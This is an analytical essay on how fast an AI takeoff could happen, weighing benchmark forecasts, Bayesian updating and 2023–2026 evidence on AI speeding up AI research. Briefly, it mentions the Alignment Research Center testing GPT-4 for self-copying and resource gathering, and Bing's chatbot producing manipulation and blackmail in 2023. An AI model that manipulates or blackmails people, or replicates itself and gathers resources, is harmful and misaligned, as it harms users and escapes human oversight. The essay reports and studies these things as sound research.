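People did almost all the work of creating GPT-4. The main exception in OpenAI's account is that GPT-4 classifiers judged GPT-4's answers during post-training, so the model supplied part of its own training signal. But people wrote the rules the classifiers applied, and used them to train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The classifiers contributed little to its exam results, which OpenAI attributes mainly to pre-training. On the multiple-choice exams, the model did equally well on average before and after it learned from human feedback.

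Believers in a takeoff in days can accept the whole record, since GPT-4 was nowhere near taking over AI research. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. In a preliminary test, the Alignment Research Center judged that it probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without help. In Yudkowsky's comparison, GPT-4 was a pile of uranium with too few layers, so its behavior can't show how fast the reaction would grow once there were enough.

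The record counts against one route to a sudden takeoff, in which a developer trains a somewhat larger model of the usual kind and unexpectedly gets something vastly more capable. GPT-4 took far more compute to train than its predecessors, and where OpenAI had predicted its performance from much smaller models, the predictions were about right. This is only modest evidence, because OpenAI predicted few abilities and left out the hardest problems. It also has little bearing on Byrnes's scenario, which relies on a different algorithm.

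Gradualists such as Christiano expect a powerful model to follow a weaker but already useful one, and GPT-3.5 comes close to fitting that description. But GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on many tests, so "gradual" has to allow for big steps from one generation to the next. And gradualists can't use the pace of 2020 to 2023 to show that an intelligence explosion would take months or years, because humans were doing the research then.

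People who expect takeoff to last years or longer can point to the tests on which GPT-4 barely improved, and to Martínez's warning that the bar exam is a poor measure of a lawyer's work. GPT-4's uneven scores fit their view that AI can score like an expert on exams long before it can do a whole job. Later progress weakens this argument. Competitive programming and contest mathematics were among GPT-4's worst subjects, and AI has since become extremely good at both, so one generation's flat scores were a poor reason to expect a lasting barrier.

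The clearest evidence from that period for a takeoff in days would have been GPT-4 improving its own successor. If OpenAI had given GPT-4 access to its code and chips, and within a week GPT-4 had found a way to make training ten times more efficient, the resulting model might then have found the next tenfold gain in less time. That would have been direct evidence of a fast and accelerating loop. Instead, people led the work on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which came out months apart.

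A large failure of OpenAI's predictions would have been weaker evidence in the same direction. If GPT-4 had reached the loss that the curve predicted for a hundred times more compute, forecasters would have had good reason to worry about unexplained leaps in later models. They would also have had reason to worry if a new algorithm had matched GPT-4 using only GPT-3's compute, because developers could immediately have run it on about 70 times as much hardware. Neither result would have shown that AI could improve itself within days, but each would have made a sudden jump at the start of takeoff easier to believe.

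## What follows when experts expected the result

OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and in July 2022 at least one outside researcher published a forecast whose range comfortably included its score on MMLU. Yet GPT-4's release made many people more worried about AI, including some who had expected a model about that good. This reaction is sometimes irrational, since people shouldn't learn much from a result they expected. But an observer who doesn't know which experts to believe can learn a lot from a result that some of them expected.

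### How far one result can move an estimate

Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. An observation that is four times as probable if the first is true makes the odds 4 to 1, which gives that hypothesis an 80% chance. An observation that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it is.

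People can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and is 90% sure that the next model will pass the bar exam. If a pass would raise the estimate to 21%, a failure has to lower it to 11%, because 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 11 = 20.

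The direction of the change can still be predictable. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence will almost certainly rise by one percentage point, but it has a 1% chance of dropping to zero.

The same rule limits how far an estimate can rise. If someone gave a result a probability of q, seeing it can't multiply their estimate of anything else by more than 1/q. For the person who was 90% sure about the bar exam, a 20% risk estimate can rise to 22.2% at most. If someone was 90% sure of GPT-4's scores, and their risk estimate went from 5% to 20% when the model came out, either they learned something besides the scores or one of their estimates was wrong. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think their own estimate has more than a 50%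 chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

### Two schools and an undecided observer

Many people had no forecast of their own and were trying to decide which experts to trust. Suppose there are two schools of thought. Members of the first put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and gave the result an 80% chance. Members of the second put the risk at 2% and gave the result a 20% chance. An observer who trusts them equally starts with a risk of

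0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

The result then arrives. It was four times as probable according to the first school, so the observer now gives that school 80% of the weight:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%.

If the result had not arrived, the weights would have shifted in the opposite direction and the risk would have fallen to 7.6%. The observer thought the two outcomes equally likely, and the average of 24.4% and 7.6% is 16%, as the rule requires.

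A committed member of the first school still puts the risk at 30% after the result, and a committed member of the second, though surprised, still puts it at 2%. But a sceptic who gave the first school even a 10% chance of being right should raise their estimate from 4.8% to about 10.6%. The people who expected the result can therefore be right to stay calm while others are right to become more worried.

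This reasoning assumes that a school's forecasts of AI progress and its estimate of the risk come from the same understanding of AI. But its members may predict test scores well because they follow trends in computing power, and get their 30% risk estimate from a separate argument about what AI systems will want. If so, a good prediction is a reason to trust their forecasts of progress, but much less of a reason to trust their risk estimate.

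The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. This is a sensible way to choose evidence in advance, because a question can't help an observer choose between the groups if both expect the same answer.

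### Timing, details and institutions

An expected result can also resolve uncertainty about timing. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Someone traveling down a river by boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. There will be a sign one mile ahead only if there is no waterfall. They will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, even though they have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

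GPT-4 could have a similar effect on someone who thought human-level AI was dangerous but might be a long way off. Suppose they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, which put the overall risk at 10%. If GPT-4 led them to raise the chance of arrival to 70%, the risk would become 14%. Even if they became certain it would arrive by then, the risk would rise only to 20%, unless they also decided that an earlier arrival left too little time to prepare.

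Forecasts of test scores also leave out most of what a new model is like. Someone could predict GPT-4's MMLU score correctly without expecting Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce manipulation and blackmail in February 2023, or people to start building autonomous agents with names like Chaos-GPT. These details are further evidence, with their own likelihood ratios, and not all of them point toward danger. Carlsmith doubts that Bing's behavior was the kind that matters most, and notes that the public was more sympathetic to concerns about AI than some pessimists had expected.

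Companies and governments also reveal how they will react. Carlsmith mentions that Google went into a "Code Red" and that Microsoft's chief executive said "the race starts today". Anyone who had expected companies to slow down as their models became more powerful had reason to worry more, even if the models were no surprise. But the magazine Asterisk reported in 2023 that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called AI an "existential risk". His statement made it a little more likely that governments would act.

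The vividness of a result is a common but weaker reason to change an estimate. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Before the model exists, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. When they use the model and find that it is, 50% feels right. If 50% is the right response to such a model, their estimate should have been 42% from the start (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

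Carlsmith suspects he made the same mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. This implies a risk of about 8% if such AI did exist, far less than he expected to feel when faced with it. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterward. He thinks it is better in such cases to admit that the old number was wrong than to keep the new one low for consistency.

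### Why GPT-4 was weak evidence about takeoff speed

GPT-4 could reasonably change an estimate of danger or timing. It should change an estimate of takeoff speed only if its scores were more probable under one view of takeoff than another. Suppose people who expect takeoff to take days and people who expect it to take years had both given the scores a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so someone who gave takeoff in days a 5% chance beforehand should still give it 5%.

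The two probabilities were probably close to equal, because neither view implied a particular exam score for a model that people had built over several years. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT-3 might one day look like a forerunner of far more powerful AI, and he could have said the same of GPT-4.

GPT-4 bears on takeoff speed indirectly, through timelines. Anyone who took it as a sign that human-level AI needs less compute than they had thought should have become slightly more confident that takeoff, as Davidson measures it, would take under a year, but hardly more confident that its last stage would take days.

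Christiano thinks the growth in AI revenue did favor the gradual view. He says gradualists expect general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while believers in a sudden takeoff expect much less. To model the sudden view, he spread the probability of takeoff evenly over six tenfold steps in annual revenue, from $10 million (about what ten people in a basement might manage) to $10 trillion. He guessed that large general models would bring in about $1 billion in 2023, two steps up the range. Takeoff had not happened at those lower levels, which ruled out a third of the sudden view's probability. Gradualists had been nearly certain that revenue would get that far before takeoff, while the probability under the sudden view was 2/3, so the evidence favored gradualism by 3 to 2.

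The table continues the same calculation for someone who began with a 50% chance of a sudden takeoff.

| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Share of the range used up | Ratio in favor of gradualism | Chance of a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 3 to 2 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 to 1 | 14% |

Byrnes objected that the sudden view had made no such prediction. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of the AI that would take off, so his view of takeoff doesn't predict their revenue. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. It would be absurd, he argued, to conclude that the law makes every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe equally likely. He also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary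 AI could earn over $1 billion, since translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry.

Christiano replied that a sudden takeoff, as he uses the term, means weaker AI doesn't transform the world first. He argued that anyone who predicts one must therefore think the revenue of weaker AI will stop growing at some level, and should be willing to name that level. He wanted anyone who put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion to explain why. Byrnes could answer that the new kind of AI might arrive before the older kind had time to earn that much, and Christiano accepted that very short timelines would make that position coherent.

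The ratio of 3 to 2 depends on where the range starts. If it starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, 2023 revenue is no evidence. Christiano's broader point is harder to dismiss, because each tenfold increase makes a low ceiling less believable. Another participant thought such small ratios couldn't be expected to change a confident person's mind. Christiano answered that ten factors of two are enough to lower someone's confidence from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody should ignore even one.

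Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on its usual path in the years before takeoff, and so far it has. But this was also weak evidence, because gradualists didn't expect output to have left that path by 2023 either. Revenue before takeoff is also a poor guide to how long the last stage would take.

### Who expected GPT-4's scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, had forecast the MMLU result. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts for two difficult benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. MATH is a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected scores of about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU for June 2022, and the best models reached 50% and 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters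 had.

After that surprise, Steinhardt made his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the best scores a year later. The best MATH score, 69.6% from a specially trained version of GPT-4, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The best MMLU score, from GPT-4 itself, was at his 66th percentile. He had correctly expected the MMLU gains to come mainly from larger models, but he forgot that developers would also train them on more data. He had already made most of the change to his expectations in response to the 2022 results, before GPT-4 came out.

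The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Some apparent foresight may have been inside knowledge. A forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's article had chosen not to answer the MMLU question in two contests after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

A larger test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2025 follow-up, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI. (QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.)

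| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

So even the specialists mostly did not expect these results, but they were less surprised. The evidence favors the specialists' picture of AI by a ratio closer to two or three to one than to the roughly 65 to 1 produced by multiplying the four likelihood ratios. Multiplying them seriously exaggerates the evidence, because progress in language models lies behind all four results, and someone who underestimated it once was likely to do so every time.

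The follow-up also tested the assumption behind the two-schools example, that better forecasters have better estimates of risk. Across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about long-term risks. This is a good reason to hesitate before raising an estimate of danger just because worried people predicted a benchmark correctly. The result isn't conclusive, since most of the questions were on subjects unrelated to AI, such as the price of hydrogen. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

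More recent forecasts have had mixed success. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test Cybench by 20 points. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a similar forecast from mid-January looked too conservative by early March.

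A forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction should adjust their forecast before the next surprise. If they think they will probably raise it by a lot, and see little chance of an equally large cut, they should raise it now.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question that would distinguish their views before it was too late to matter. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as developers spending $10 trillion to train one model, but none would be settled soon. They ended up asking whether an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

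Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because he would take gold as evidence that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth growth in scale. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If he gave gold exactly an 8% chance, he should have lowered his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28% when no AI won it. Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, meaning a factor of two, because he had given that result twice the probability Christiano had, whereas Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit if no AI won.

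In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

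Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought gold unlikely when he gave his figure. His probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is only weak evidence for either view of takeoff. Christiano had warned that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving. By 2025, however, companies were spending heavily on general reasoning models, and OpenAI said it had reached gold without a narrow method designed for the task. Gradualists expect rapid gains after heavy investment, so the result is better evidence for short timelines than for a hard takeoff.

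### Who changed their minds in 2023, and about what

The best-known change of mind was Geoffrey Hinton's. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also began to warn publicly about the danger, which the shorter timeline made more urgent. Neither change required him to revise his view of how long takeoff would last.

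Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence quotes this remark and one from Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and now felt "a certain kind of terror". Bengio was describing how fast people had improved AI, which bears on timing. Hofstadter changed his mind about both timing and danger. When Hofstadter spoke of accelerating progress, he meant progress that human researchers had already made.

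AI Impacts provides the broadest evidence, because it put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in mid-2022 and in the fall of 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in the later survey. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

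| Question | 2022 | 2023 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 | Timing |
| Year by which full automation of all occupations has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2164 | 2116 | Timing |
| Median chance of explosive technological progress two years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | Speed |
| Median chance that AI is vastly better than people two years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | Speed |
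| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | Danger |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 14% | 9% | Danger |

The expected dates moved by 13 and 48 years, but the median answers about speed stayed the same and had hardly changed since 2016. A takeoff in days would also be complete within two years, so a respondent who gave the median answer of 10% for takeoff within two years should give at most 10% for takeoff in days. The median estimate of danger also stayed the same, and the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell.

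These numbers are rough. People tend to answer in round figures, which can hide small changes, and only 15% of those invited took part in 2023. The answers also depended on the wording, since respondents who named a year for a given probability expected human-level AI in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year implied 34. But the wording stayed nearly the same between the surveys, so it is unlikely to explain why forecasts of timing changed and forecasts of speed didn't.

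Christiano did change his estimate of takeoff speed. He had given a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four years, and later raised this to between 40% and 50%. Over the same period, he lowered his chance of the most abrupt kind of takeoff to under 10%. These changes are compatible because quite gradual growth can meet his definition of fast. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays constant. In the year when AI goes from equaling human output to producing three times as much, total output doubles. Total output also roughly doubles over the four years before that, as AI goes from producing almost nothing to equaling human output. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the threshold for a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI growing at that rate takes years to overtake human output.

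## Whether progress has accelerated since GPT-4

AI progress has sped up at least twice since GPT-4, once around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, and again from late 2025, when AI was taking on much more of the research at Anthropic. People caused the 2024 acceleration. The more recent one could be the start of the feedback loop that a takeoff in days needs, but most of the evidence for it comes from one company.

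### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Most benchmarks are bad at showing acceleration, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers switch to a harder test with a different scale. METR's time horizon uses human working time as the scale. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR timed experts on three sets of tasks. The shortest are 66 fragments of a software developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The longest are research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

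METR gives each model the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

The estimates for all but the last model in this table come from the newsletter Understanding AI. METR has only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview because its test has too few long tasks.

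| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised test that METR released in January 2026, similarly puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Even at the faster pace, the horizon would take more than two years to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a year of full-time work, which is about 2,000 hours, or just over seven doublings away. To get there in a week, it would have to double every 23 hours.

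A 50% success rate is also too low for an AI that has to improve itself unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a logistic curve through those two points, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third, and 90% reliability extends only to tasks of about seven minutes. By May 2026, METR's longest horizon at 80% reliability had risen to 3.1 hours.

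According to Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A steeper curve could still mislead forecasters. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If AI ever gets that good, its horizon must rise sharply at some point, even if the underlying progress is steady.

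### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around saturated tests by combining many of them. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and each model an ability, C, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores it has. Suppose s is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 20 points better scores 88%, and one 40 points better scores 98%. Each benchmark therefore tells models apart only near its own difficulty, and the index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

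Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend.

The points have no natural unit, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not be as large an advance as a rise from 130 to 140. The index can also miss the abilities that matter most for takeoff. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, discusses an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points, or about a month's progress, above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, but much higher on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give it a full set of general skills.

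### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described those three best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

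Developers made several changes at about the same time, including using much more reinforcement learning after pre-training and having their models do more computation before answering. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much compute on the same budget, but after that it can only double. Such a slowdown would make the 2024 acceleration a "growth spurt" in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, with people doing most of the work.

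Adding companies' revenues together can also make growth appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

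### From high school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics gives the clearest record of AI crossing the human range. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored lower on the AMC 10, a high school contest, than a blank answer sheet would have. In July 2025, 28 months later, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, 16 months after that, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to answer since 1859.

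AI took three years and eight months to pass through the human range. That is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Yudkowsky's claim that an improving AI would do so in a moment. It fits better with a looser reading, that the passage would be short relative to the history of AI research, since it took roughly a twentieth of the field's seventy or so years.

If anything, mathematics probably understates how long the crossing takes in general. Developers can check many mathematical answers automatically, which gives a model endless practice. GPT-4 also started partway through the crossing, since most adults would do badly on the AMC 10. These dates alone don't show acceleration, even though the final stretch took less time than the one before it, because nobody knows how to compare the distance from a school contest to an olympiad medal with the distance from there to the Riemann hypothesis.

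The progress from GPT-4 to its latest successors took about 3.7 years at a mostly human pace of research. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, developers needed roughly 5,000 times as much of it by the end of that period. An AI in charge of its own development would have to work about 190 times faster to make the same progress in a week, and the record doesn't show whether it could.

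### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has come closest to measuring the feedback loop directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the benchmark scores of unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

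Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work, and that a colleague without that conflict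 had reviewed this person's contribution.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the other choices in the analysis. With different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

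Unreleased models make a lasting increase in the pace of progress more plausible. The public models alone could be read as one big jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic was thus finishing a model every month or two, which is fast, but a takeoff in days would need several within a week.

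METR's overall estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up rests partly on evidence that isn't public, and most of the team agreed with it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

AI seems to help researchers try more experiments. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more of them. AI still worked mainly as an assistant and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks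 had changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's own numbers are more dramatic. For example, it reports that AI completed 26% of research work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no AI system can yet design and build its successor alone.

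Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024, though writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and other people at METR disagree with the conclusion.

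In informal polls in October, staff put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average, roughly double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, it had criticized an earlier survey of the company's staff because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions badly. METR's own research also found that AI in early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, though METR (2026) reports that newer models speed them up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

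Still, a twelvefold gain at the desk and a twofold gain in AI progress are less contradictory than they look. Greenblatt uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labor becomes 12 times as productive and research compute doesn't change, software improves 3.9 times as fast. Physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, so overall progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast, at the growth rates that Davidson and colleagues use for compute and algorithms. The poll's result therefore isn't absurd, though it may still be badly wrong.

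Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that conclusion because its most concrete tests were saturating.

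The private version of that report was less reassuring, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

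### The AI Futures Project's surprise

The same day, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts, mostly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up for the year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

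Under Greenblatt's formula and the same growth rates, researchers would have to become nearly six times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

The project used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
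| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in productivity as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they all rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If the 1.7 is too high, several of the dates are too early. Most of the simpler methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, and this omission would make their dates too late.

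One of the project's calculations also bears on the length of takeoff. It uses a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Even on that assumption, which favors a fast takeoff, AI progress would accelerate for many months first.

### Other causes of the speed-up

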